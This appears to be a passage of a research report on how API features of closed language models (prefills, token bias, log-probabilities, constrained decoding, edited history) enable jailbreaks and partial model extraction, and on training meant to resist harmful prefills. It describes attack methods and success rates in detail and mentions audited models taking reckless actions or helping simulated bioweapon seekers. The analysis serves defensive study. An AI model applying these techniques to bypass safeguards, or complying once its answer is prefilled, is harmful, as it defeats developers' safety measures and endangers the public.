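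|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Nov 2026) | Rejected | Rejected | No | No | Yes | Rejected | Yes, with a check on saved reasoning |
| OpenAI (2025) | No, starts a new message | Temperature and top-p, but not while a model reasons | Older chat API, non-reasoning models | Yes, but not while a model reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, reasoning encrypted |
| Google (2025) | None documented | Temperature, top-p, top-k | No | Some models | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a check on some saved reasoning |
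| xAI (2025) | None documented | Temperature and top-p | No | Some models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral (2025) | Yes | Temperature and top-p | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek (2025) | Yes, in beta | Temperature and top-p, without effect on the reasoning model | No | Yes, but not on the reasoning model | JSON only | Yes, on the non-reasoning model | Yes |
| Moonshot (2025) | Yes | Temperature and top-p | No | None documented | JSON only | No | Yes |
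| Cohere (2025) | None documented | Temperature, top-p, top-k | No | Chosen tokens only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot let developers flag the final assistant message so that the service continues it. DeepSeek's API also has a field for the reasoning stage, so a user can write the text in which a reasoning model might otherwise decide to refuse. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine prefilled DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API in May 2026, so the feature isn't limited to older models.

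Blocking prefills would do little to protect a model whose weights are public, because users could run it themselves or go to another host. Groq, for example, offers prefilling for every text model it hosts (*Assistant Message Prefilling*). But Mistral has also sold models, such as Mistral Medium 3, without releasing their weights. Its prefill flag gave users of a closed model much the same control over the start of an answer as they would have on their own machine.

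OpenAI's restrictions depend mainly on whether the model is reasoning. Its first reasoning models, introduced in 2024, had a fixed temperature and top-p and did not return log-probabilities. GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, supported all three again, but only with reasoning switched off.

The last three columns show less obvious forms of control. If a schema allows only one value for a field, the model has to write that value exactly, so a developer can dictate text inside the answer without prefilling it. A provider can limit which schemas it accepts and check the finished answer. A reasoning model also normally reasons before the constraint applies.

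Forcing a tool call restricts how the model's answer can begin. Tools are outside programs, such as a search engine or a calendar, that a model uses by writing a request in a fixed format. If the developer requires a call, the model has to write a tool's name and inputs, so it can't begin with a refusal. It could still put a refusal or useless values into the inputs, but its training examples probably contain few refusals of that kind.

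Nearly every provider also lets developers rewrite the conversation history, because chat APIs traditionally require them to resend the whole conversation with each request. They can therefore add replies that the model never gave.

### How token bias and log-probabilities leaked part of a model

Token bias is the rarest control in the table, partly because attackers can use it to extract part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined it with log-probabilities to recover the last layer of several OpenAI models.

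A language model's last step turns a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

$W$ is a table of parameters with one row per token and $d$ columns. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while $d$ is a few thousand, so the logits can vary in only $d$ independent ways.

In a toy model with three tokens and $d=1$, let $W$ be the column $(3, 1, -2)$. Since $h$ is a single number, every set of logits is a multiple of that column. One prompt might give $(6, 2, -4)$ and another $(-3, -1, 2)$. Anyone who sees both can tell that $d$ is 1 and work out $W$ except for its scale.

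For a real model, the attacker collects the logits for more than $d$ different prompts and puts them in one table. The singular value decomposition of this table gives the number of independent directions in it, which is $d$. It also gives the last layer $W$, up to an unknown $d \times d$ transformation. The attacker can't determine that transformation from outside the model, because for any invertible $S$, a model with last layer $WS$ and internal numbers $S^{-1}h$ gives exactly the same output.

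OpenAI's API didn't return full sets of logits. It returned log-probabilities for at most five of the likeliest tokens, and that is where token bias came in. The attacker picks a reference token $r$ and any other token $i$, and adds the same large number $B$ to both. Both then rank among the top five, and the difference between their log-probabilities is

$$\log \tilde P(i) - \log \tilde P(r) = (z_i + B) - (z_r + B) = z_i - z_r$$

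Subtracting one token's log probability from the other's cancels both the bias and the normalising sum in the softmax. If the reference token has a logit of 5 and the other has −3, adding 20 to both gives 25 and 17, and the difference is still 8. Each request covers four tokens plus the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 requests per prompt. Each request is cheap because it needs only one token of output.

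The team recovered the entire last layer of OpenAI's small models ada and babbage for under $20, and found that $d$ was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also recovered $d$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't publish it, and estimated that recovering that model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The last layer alone isn't enough to run a copy of a model, but OpenAI had kept this information secret, and the team obtained it through two ordinary features of the API.

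Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The paper discusses several possible changes. A provider could remove token bias, though developers use it for legitimate purposes such as keeping an answer within a fixed set of words. It could let developers ban tokens but not boost them. It could also refuse requests that combine token bias with log-probabilities, which the researchers thought would make the attack about ten times as expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had similarly stopped developers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeats the prompt in the output.

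None of these changes stops the attack entirely if users can still bias tokens. An attacker who can't see log-probabilities can set the temperature to zero and raise the bias on a token in steps until the model outputs it instead of the most likely token. The bias needed shows the gap between the two tokens' logits, but finding it takes many more requests.

The same trick would help attackers jailbreak a model. Log-probabilities can guide a search for better prompts only if the compliant opening is among the tokens that the API reports. By adding a bias, an attacker could measure the probability of any opening token, even a very unlikely one. A restriction that protects a model's parameters therefore also hinders this search.

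OpenAI later left token bias out of its reasoning models and the Responses API, which it introduced in 2025. The timing doesn't show that the attack prompted those decisions.

### How Anthropic withdrew its controls

Anthropic never offered token bias or log-probabilities in its chat API, but it promoted prefilling, in which the user writes the start of Claude's answer. In mid-2025, its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* described this to developers as a "unique ability to guide its responses". According to a later version, *Prefill Claude’s response*, prefilling an opening brace makes Claude skip its introduction and output JSON, a common machine-readable format, and prefilling a character's name in brackets helps it stay in role through a long conversation. Prefilling didn't work with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for an optional reasoning stage, so users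 couldn't write the start of Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic was still expanding prefilling in January 2025, when it allowed prefills in requests that use tools, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Its first small restriction came in August 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1, for which developers could set temperature or top-p but not both. Anthropic applied the same rule to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

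In November 2025 Anthropic introduced structured outputs, which guarantee that an answer fits a given schema, and the feature left its test phase on 29 January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, doesn't accept prefills. According to *Model Migration Guide*, neither does Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February. On these models, a request that ends with an assistant message fails. In June, a user who was running Opus 4.6 through Google posted the error in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*: "The conversation must end with a user message."

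The release notes give no reason for the change. Preventing jailbreaks that write the opening of the model's answer is an obvious possible motive. Another explanation fits equally well, because the change came soon after the launch of structured outputs, which were a more reliable replacement for the main advertised use of prefills.

With Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting non-default values for temperature, top-p or top-k. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 have the same restriction. On 21 October, Anthropic released a new version of the API that removes the three settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, developers should leave them out and use prompting instead. Developers who stay on an earlier version of the API can still change the settings on models older than Opus 4.7.

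Fixing Claude's temperature at 1 takes little away from an attacker. The setting only ranged from 0 to 1, with a default of 1, so users could never raise it above 1 to flatten the model's probabilities, as they can with an open-weight model. Answers at a temperature of 1 are also random, so an attacker can still gain from repeating a request.

Users have also lost the ability to switch off Claude's reasoning. Fable 5, released in June, always has adaptive thinking on, so the model decides when and how much to reason. Opus 5 let users disable reasoning only at its lower and middle effort settings, and Opus 5.5, released in September, doesn't let them disable it at all. This could matter for safety, since GPT-OSS lost most of its resistance to prefills when Struppek and colleagues left its reasoning empty. But Anthropic doesn't present always-on reasoning as a protection against jailbreaks,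 and a model that decides when to reason may sometimes skip it.

Anthropic removed forced tool calls in September. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error if a developer requires the model to call a tool, whether a specific tool or any available one. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends strict tool use, which guarantees that the inputs fit a schema if the model makes a call. Developers have to ask for the call itself in the prompt, so the model can again refuse in plain text.

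### The check on edited history

Anthropic gives explicit reasons for its latest restriction, which concerns the conversation before a piece of saved reasoning.

When Claude reasons, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer sends back with the conversation in the next request. On the affected models, the API uses a signature in the block to check that the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude wrote it. If the developer has changed any of them, the request fails. Developers can instead have the API drop the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without seeing that reasoning.

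The main reason is distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning by editing what came before a thinking block. A competitor could then train on that reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, an article for customers, describes campaigns that do this with thousands of fake accounts. The company also warns that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards Anthropic built around its own models.

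Anthropic's developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, adds that the check stops people from reusing reasoning written under one set of instructions with a different and possibly hostile set. The attack this prevents is closer to that of Struppek and colleagues, who used forged safety assessments against open-weight models. Claude users can't forge such an assessment because they can't produce a valid signature for it. Without the check, however, they might obtain genuine reasoning that approves a harmless request and then edit the request.

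Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, apply it to every account, though only organisations verified by Anthropic can use Mythos 5.2. On these two models, a thinking block also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, which stops people from moving saved reasoning to a new account after a ban.

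The check protects only the reasoning. A developer can delete all the thinking blocks and freely edit the visible messages, and Anthropic suggests removing the blocks as one way to fix a failed request. Someone can still send invented exchanges, which other safeguards have to handle.

### Which Claude models still accept prefills

Three generally available Claude models from before version 4.6 remained on Anthropic's own platform in mid-November 2026.

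| Model | Status in mid-November 2026 | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Deprecated | 30 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Active | Not before 24 November 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Active | Not before 15 October 2026 |

Anthropic warned in October that prefills written for Haiku 4.5 can fail on its successor, which implies that Haiku 4.5 still accepts them. The prefilling guide and the cut-off at version 4.6 imply the same for the other two, as long as extended thinking is off.

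The retirement dates that Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 by May 2026 are only the earliest possible ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and as of mid-November 2026 it had not announced a retirement for either. If it keeps that promise, both will remain available until at least mid-January 2027.

Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules, so Claude models can remain available there after Anthropic retires them from its own API. Claude Haiku 3.5, for instance, was still available on both after Anthropic retired it in February 2026. Researchers can also apply to Anthropic for continued access to some retired models.

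### Differences between resellers

Many developers use Claude through another company, whose rules may differ. For example, Anthropic's API returns an error when someone sets the temperature on Opus 4.7, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, accepts the request and ignores the setting.

This could easily mislead a researcher. Someone who tried many temperatures through OpenRouter, as Huang's team did on open-weight models, would have sent the same request many times at the default temperature. If the success rate rose, they might attribute the increase to temperature when it came from repeated attempts. If the rate stayed flat, they might conclude that the model was robust to temperature changes, even though the temperature had never changed.

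The check on edited history also varies by provider. For Fable 5.1, OpenRouter leaves enforcement to the provider that handles the request, and some providers already reject edited histories. The ban on prefills is more uniform. Agno had to handle it on Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

### What developers lost

The most common uses of prefilling now have good substitutes. A schema guarantees valid JSON, which prefilling an opening brace only made likely. Developers can ask Claude in the prompt to skip the introduction, and can describe a character in the system prompt. Anthropic also lets them add system instructions or tools partway through a conversation without editing earlier messages, which the check on history would block. Its API can also summarise old messages when a conversation grows too long.

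With most of these substitutes, developers can only ask the model for what the old controls guaranteed. A prefill fixed the first words of an answer, and a forced tool call ensured that the model called the tool. Developers who relied on either now have to check the output and retry when the model does something else. Developers who set the temperature to zero to get nearly the same answer every time have no equivalent setting on the newer models.

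Blocking prefills stops attackers from using them, but it also stops outside safety researchers from measuring directly whether a model would recover from a harmful opening. Researchers can still run this test on Sonnet 4.5 while it remains available, but not on Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

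## How did closed models hold up when tested through those controls?

In 2024, researchers with access to prefills on Claude and log-probabilities on GPT models got harmful answers to nearly every request they sent. Later tests of closed models report attack success rates from under 1% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tests' requests, prompts and number of tries. In some tests, the service may not have continued the prefilled text.

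### Prefills and log-probabilities in 2024

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) tested six Claude models and three GPT models through their APIs, using the same 50 AdvBench requests for each. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4, as judge, gave it 10 out of 10. The researchers also read the answers themselves. Most attacks used a long prompt template with rules about how to answer and which refusal phrases to avoid.

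One attack on Claude combined the template with a prefill and retried when an attempt failed. Another used the template without a prefill and added a string of characters optimised on GPT-4.

| Model | Template and optimised string | Template and prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
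| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

Prefilling gave attackers a large advantage only on Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. On the other four models, an attacker who could only send messages did almost as well. The result for Claude 2.1 is the least certain, because the attack took up to 100 restarts and the judge wrongly flagged several of that model's answers.

OpenAI didn't offer prefilling, but from December 2023 its API returned the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. The researchers used these to guide a random search. A program adds a string to the request, then changes a few of the string's tokens at random, up to 10,000 times, keeping each change that makes an agreeing first word more likely. A single change might move that word's log-probability only from −9 to −8.8, and the model still refuses. Once many small gains have raised it to −1, the model opens with that word about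 37% of the time.

The search helped more on some models than on others. The template alone succeeded on all 50 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4 Turbo it succeeded on 28%, and the search raised that to 96%. The standard template failed on every request to GPT-4o, but a version written for that model succeeded on 72%, and the search raised that to 100%. The log-probabilities used in the search were noisy, varying across 1,000 identical requests to GPT-4 Turbo even with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed.

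These results are now mostly out of date. Anthropic has rejected prefills on its new models since Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's models don't return log-probabilities while they reason. In 2024, one variant of the search, which relied on token bias, had already stopped working because OpenAI had changed its API so that the bias no longer affected the reported log-probabilities.

### Prefills without the elaborate prompt

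A year later, a prefill on its own did much worse against Claude. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent all 520 AdvBench requests to six models chosen because they accept prefills. They tried a fixed opening that agreed to the request, and one that a second language model rewrote after each failure. They also combined the fixed opening with ReNeLLM, an existing attack that rewords the request and places it in a scenario. The table gives the success rates, as judged by a language model that the paper doesn't name.

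| Model | Unrelated opening | Fixed opening | Rewritten opening | ReNeLLM | ReNeLLM and fixed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (open-weight) | 4.4% | 57.1% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.2% | 48.7% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 1.9% | 36.5% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 87.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 91.0% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.2% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 63.7% | 74.4% |
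| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.5% | 12.1% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 72.7% |

The unrelated opening was a control to check whether any text in the assistant's turn would have the same effect. In another control, the team asked for the agreeing opening in the user's message instead of forcing it. That worked on at most 1.2% of requests, so the position of the words mattered. The rewritten opening can't be compared fairly with the fixed one, because the team tried several versions and stopped as soon as the judge reported a success. The team doesn't give the maximum number of tries.

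Prefilling Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate of 100% in the 2024 study but only 12.1% when Li's team used a fixed opening. The difference is most likely due to the prompt. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined their prefill with a template that was already very effective on its own, while Li's team sent the plain request. When Li's team also reworded the request, the prefill raised the success rate on this model by 35 percentage points. The two studies may also have tested different versions of the model, and Anthropic may have changed its filters in between.

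When Li and colleagues used the rewritten openings, Claude's answers often broke off after a few words. They suspected that a separate detector was stopping the answers once they turned harmful. If so, the low rates in the Claude rows are partly due to that detector.

The GPT and Gemini rows are also in doubt because those models may not have continued the prefilled text. OpenAI's chat API normally treats a final assistant message as finished and starts a new one, and Google documents no prefilling for Gemini. The team says support for prefills was confirmed on all six models but doesn't explain how. The 91.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo may therefore come from a model that read an agreeing message as its own earlier reply and then wrote a fresh answer. The control with an unrelated opening can't rule this out, since an agreeing earlier reply would also have more influence than an irrelevant one.

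### Trend Micro's low rates

The same doubt applies much more strongly to a widely quoted 2026 test. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, tested models from several providers with 14 kinds of attack. Some were simple openings that agreed to the request, some presented the request as a formatting task, and some added invented earlier turns in which the model had promised to comply. The requests asked for malicious code or the model's hidden system prompt.

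| Closed model | Service | Successes in 420 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 66 | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Google Vertex AI | 35 | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft Azure | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | Service rejected the prefill | 0% |

These figures are shares of attempts, whereas the other studies report shares of requests. If 30 requests each went through all 14 kinds of attack, the 66 successes on Gemini could come from as few as five requests or from all 30, so the rate per request could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. The number of requests is unclear, because the write-up describes two objectives with 30 prompts each, which would make 840 attempts per model. It also gives the number of models as eleven but lists ten.

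The published GPT-4o example suggests that the service didn't continue the forced text. That text begins a JSON object with a field called "response", but the answer starts a second JSON object with a field called "script" instead of filling in the first field. According to the write-up, models on Azure also accept the prefill but "may backtrack", as one would expect if each answer were a new message. The 1.4% and 0.5% results are therefore weak evidence about how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini would respond to a true prefill.

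The results for open-weight models raise the same suspicion. Trend Micro ran Qwen3-32B on its own servers and measured a success rate of 3.3%. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, whose attack it was reproducing, got harmful answers from the smaller Qwen3-8B on 61% of requests with their standard prefill. Different requests may account for some of the gap, but if Trend Micro's server closed the assistant's turn before the model began writing, the low rate would have the same cause as on Azure.

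Most of the successful attacks used the invented earlier turns, so they depended on an editable history as much as on prefilling. The tests also lacked a run without an attack for comparison, and the write-up doesn't name the judge. These gaps matter most for the models with the lowest success rates. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 200 would produce about two false successes in 420 attempts, which is the number recorded for GPT-4o-mini. Even so, Do concludes that every model that accepted a prefill was at least partially vulnerable. Trend Micro sells the scanner that ran the tests, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

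To explain why OpenAI doesn't offer prefills, the write-up quotes an OpenAI engineer who told a developer on the company's forum that prefilling is so effective that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training."

### When the format leaves no room for a refusal

OpenAI does let developers dictate the format of an answer, and that turns out to give an attacker some of the same power. At each step of constrained decoding, the program finds the set $V_G$ of tokens that could still lead to a text that fits the grammar $G$. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

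$$P_G(y_t) = \frac{P(y_t)\,\mathbb{1}[y_t \in V_G]}{\sum_{v \in V_G} P(v)}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the token is in the set and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives 99% to a token that begins a refusal, 0.8% to one that begins a program and 0.2% to other tokens that could also begin a program. If the grammar only allows a programming language, a refusal in English doesn't fit it, so the refusal token's probability drops to zero and that of the program's first token rises to 80%. Even if more safety training of the usual kind raised the refusal token to 99.99%, the constraint would still remove it.

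The grammar allows harmless programs as well as harmful ones, so the model's output depends on what it has learned to do when it can't refuse in words. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested this on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini through OpenAI's API, constraining their answers with an ordinary Python grammar. The requests for malicious code came from two published sets, 182 from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether each answer was harmful and, separately, whether the code did what the request asked.

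| Model and request set | Harmful, no grammar | Harmful, Python grammar | Does what was asked, no grammar | Does what was asked, Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, RMCBench | 32.1% | 55.5% | 26.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5, MalwareBench | 31.9% | 50.1% | 4.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, RMCBench | 27.8% | 53.5% | 26.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, MalwareBench | 22.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 20.6% |

The judge rated GPT-5's answers to about a third of the plain requests as harmful, so either some of the requests were fairly mild or the judge was strict. The rates at which the code did what was asked are more informative, and the grammar raised each of them by 13 to 19 percentage points. One rival attack, which uses no grammar and disguises the request as a note describing a code change, came close on RMCBench. There, 53.3% of GPT-5's answers to it were harmful, though fewer (33.3%) did what was asked.

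Both OpenAI models often responded to the constraint by writing a program that does nothing, which looks like a refusal in the only form the grammar allowed. When the researchers removed the statement the models used to do this, GPT-5's share of harmful outputs on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%. MiniMax-M2.7, accessed through a hosting company, was much more vulnerable. The original grammar alone raised its rate on RMCBench from 20.3% to 85.5%.

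An attacker can also use a schema to write part of the answer. Fields with only one permitted value can hold a harmful question and the start of a compliant reply, with the next field left open for the model to fill. This is nearly the same as prefilling, which OpenAI had declined to offer partly for safety reasons. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this attack, first in March 2025 and then in an extended version for a security conference in November 2026. With GPT-4o as the judge, forced fields raised the success rate on AdvBench from 1.2% to 100% on GPT-4o and from 17.5% to 95.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

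This version is easy to catch because the harmful text is visible in the schema. When a separate safety model checked each schema, the average success rate on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 95.8% to 7.9%. The team then split the request between the message and the schema, so that neither part looks harmful and the model has to combine them. This split attack succeeded on 94.3% of requests to GPT-5 and 99.5% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over five request sets. The safety model that checked schemas flagged 1.7% of these attacks. GPT-4o flagged 24.2% when it read the message and schema together, and 5.3% when they arrived in separate turns.

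It's hard to tell how much of that success comes from the constraint. Splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces is already a known way to disguise it, and the team reports no results for plain requests to GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack also depends on the model's ability to solve the puzzle. Its average success rate was 86.4% against GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded only 24% of the time in a small test of 50 requests to the open-weight Llama-3-8B. The researchers attribute the lower rates to weaker reasoning, which would make more capable models easier targets for this attack.

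Zhang, Li and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their findings in early 2025. They can't see what either company changed internally, but the split version still worked on GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. The maintainers of XGrammar, a widely used open-source program for constrained decoding, acknowledged the vulnerability. Neither team tested Claude. Zhang, Li and colleagues left it out because it had no equivalent feature at the time. Anthropic introduced structured outputs in November 2025.

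### Starting Claude partway through a bad conversation

A developer can still prefill its own models' answers with any text, so its published tests can cover attacks that outsiders can no longer run. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an automated audit in which another model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Two different investigator models each ran about 1,300 scenarios, and a separate judge scored every session on several dozen measures. The investigators could write the system prompt, invent tool results and write text in Claude's turns.

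One measure Anthropic publishes is "full-turn prefill susceptibility", which scores how badly Claude behaves after the investigator has inserted complete harmful messages written as if by Claude. Users can still send invented history of this kind. The measure excludes the prefilling that attackers use, which leaves the last message unfinished for Claude to complete and which Anthropic calls "more powerful" in a footnote. The score is an average on a scale that goes up to 10, so it can't be converted into an attack success rate.

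Other scenarios start Claude partway through a task. Some continue real sessions in which a model had done something reckless, and 23 start from real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. Continuing real sessions helps with testing because Opus 4.8 easily told fully simulated conversations from real ones, but had more trouble when nearly all of a transcript came from a real session.

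Anthropic doesn't give separate results for these scenarios. It reports that Opus 4.8 took significantly fewer reckless and destructive actions than the two previous Opus models and cooperated with misuse much less than earlier models. It also reports that the model sometimes complied with extreme requests without an elaborate jailbreak, including giving substantial help to simulated users trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic relies on filters in its products to handle such requests, but the audit tested the model without them.

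### Was it the model or the filter?

An output classifier is a second model that reads the answer and stops or replaces it if the content is harmful. It suits these attacks because forcing an agreeing opening skips the point where the model usually refuses, but the rest of the answer still looks harmful. A filter on incoming messages is easier to get around because, in the schema attacks, the message is harmless and the harmful request is either in the schema or appears only when the model assembles it. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Google often leave output filtering out of their APIs because it is slow, expensive and prone to false alarms.

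An outside tester can't tell from a low attack success rate whether the model rarely gives harmful answers or a filter blocks them. For example, a model that gives harmful answers to 60% of prefilled requests, with a classifier that catches 95% of those answers, has the same 3% attack success rate as a model that gives harmful answers to 3% of requests and has no classifier. If an attacker disguises the answers so that the classifier misses them, such as by having the model write in code, the first service's rate rises to 60% while the second's stays at 3%.

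Outside researchers have looked for signs of a filter, but the signs are ambiguous. When Zhang, Li and colleagues sent the 520 AdvBench requests to GPT-4o, about 94% of the replies were short refusals in nearly identical words. The researchers concluded that an external filter had substituted these for the model's own answers. Another 25 replies were longer refusals, which they attributed to the model, and six were harmful. But a model can produce stock refusals without a filter, as Llama-2-7B-Chat did in Qi and colleagues' tests. The shortened Claude answers that Li and colleagues saw are better evidence of a filter, because a model's own refusals usually end with a complete sentence.

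A developer can measure the two separately. Anthropic did so for prompt injection, a related problem in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to take over the model. Professional testers prepared attacks in 129 web environments, and each model faced ten attempts per environment. The table gives the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded while the model was using its reasoning stage.

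| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 12.4% |

The testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Even so, the rates in the first column reflect the models themselves much more than those in the second. Mythos Preview is by far the hardest to take over on its own, yet with safeguards it has a higher rate than Opus 4.8. Safeguards also don't help equally everywhere. When the models operated a desktop computer and the attacker had 200 attempts, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 50.0% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a difference of one test case out of 14. The 3.9% rate for the browser with safeguards can't be used to estimate the 62.8% rate without them or the 57.1% rate on the desktop.

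## Can a model be made to resist when someone else starts its answer?

Extra safety training can cut the success rate of short prefills on an older Llama model from around 50% to under 5%. The protection weakens as the prefill gets longer, and the training makes some models refuse many more harmless requests. Checks that run alongside the model are more robust, but only when someone other than the attacker runs the model.

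### Training on answers that begin badly

Ordinary safety training contains almost no answers that begin to comply and then stop, so Qi and colleagues set out to add some.

Each new training example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The researchers keep the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and train the model to continue with the refusal. The result reads oddly, because the refusal may start in the middle of a sentence. The full training objective is

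$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term makes a refusal likely after $k$ harmful tokens. Half the time $k$ is 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term pairs harmless instructions $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, so that the model keeps answering them as before. The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.2, balances the two terms.

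The team used only 256 harmful examples. It added this training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat, because Meta hasn't published the procedure it used to align the model.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
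| Optimised string, the team's 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, the team's 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings, a set called MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training helped against every attack, but least against optimised strings. A program can search for a string that works on a particular model, whereas the prefills were the first words of answers the team had already collected. All four prefill lengths also fall within the 1 to 100 tokens that the training covered, so the table doesn't show how well the model resists longer prefills.

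The model seemed to become only slightly less helpful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so it doesn't measure whether the model now refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used the same kind of training as a baseline on five open-weight models and tested whether the models still answered harmless questions. They asked each model 50 questions from XSTest that are harmless but written to sound harmful. Llama-3-8B answered 98% of them before the training and 26% after. Llama-2-7B fell from 72% to 30%, and Gemma-2-2B from 98% to 40%. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-9B still answered nearly all of them. On Gemma-2-9B,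 however, the training lowered the average success rate of six attacks that reword or disguise the request only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

So the small loss in performance that Qi and colleagues reported doesn't carry over to every model or every test. The recipe has several adjustable parts, including the mix of harmful and harmless examples, and a developer with the full training procedure could probably find a better balance than an outsider working on a finished model.

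### Longer prefills

If a model has only learned to recover within the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, an attacker can write the first 500. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models with harmful openings of different lengths. They needed long harmful answers, which well-aligned models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's service until it answered every harmful request they tried. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then made other models continue from the first $d$ tokens of one of these answers and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase.

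After 500 forced tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 0% to 1.3% of requests, depending on the request set, while a version with Qi-style training refused 47.0% to 61.3%. The training still helped when the prefill was five times as long as the longest in its examples, but about half of the protection was gone. Claude Sonnet 4, which the team considers strongly aligned beyond the opening of an answer, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 forced tokens.

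These refusal rates probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A model counts as not refusing if it drifts into vague or harmless text without a stock refusal phrase, or if it refuses only after 60 tokens. Subtracting a refusal rate from 100% therefore doesn't give the attack success rate.

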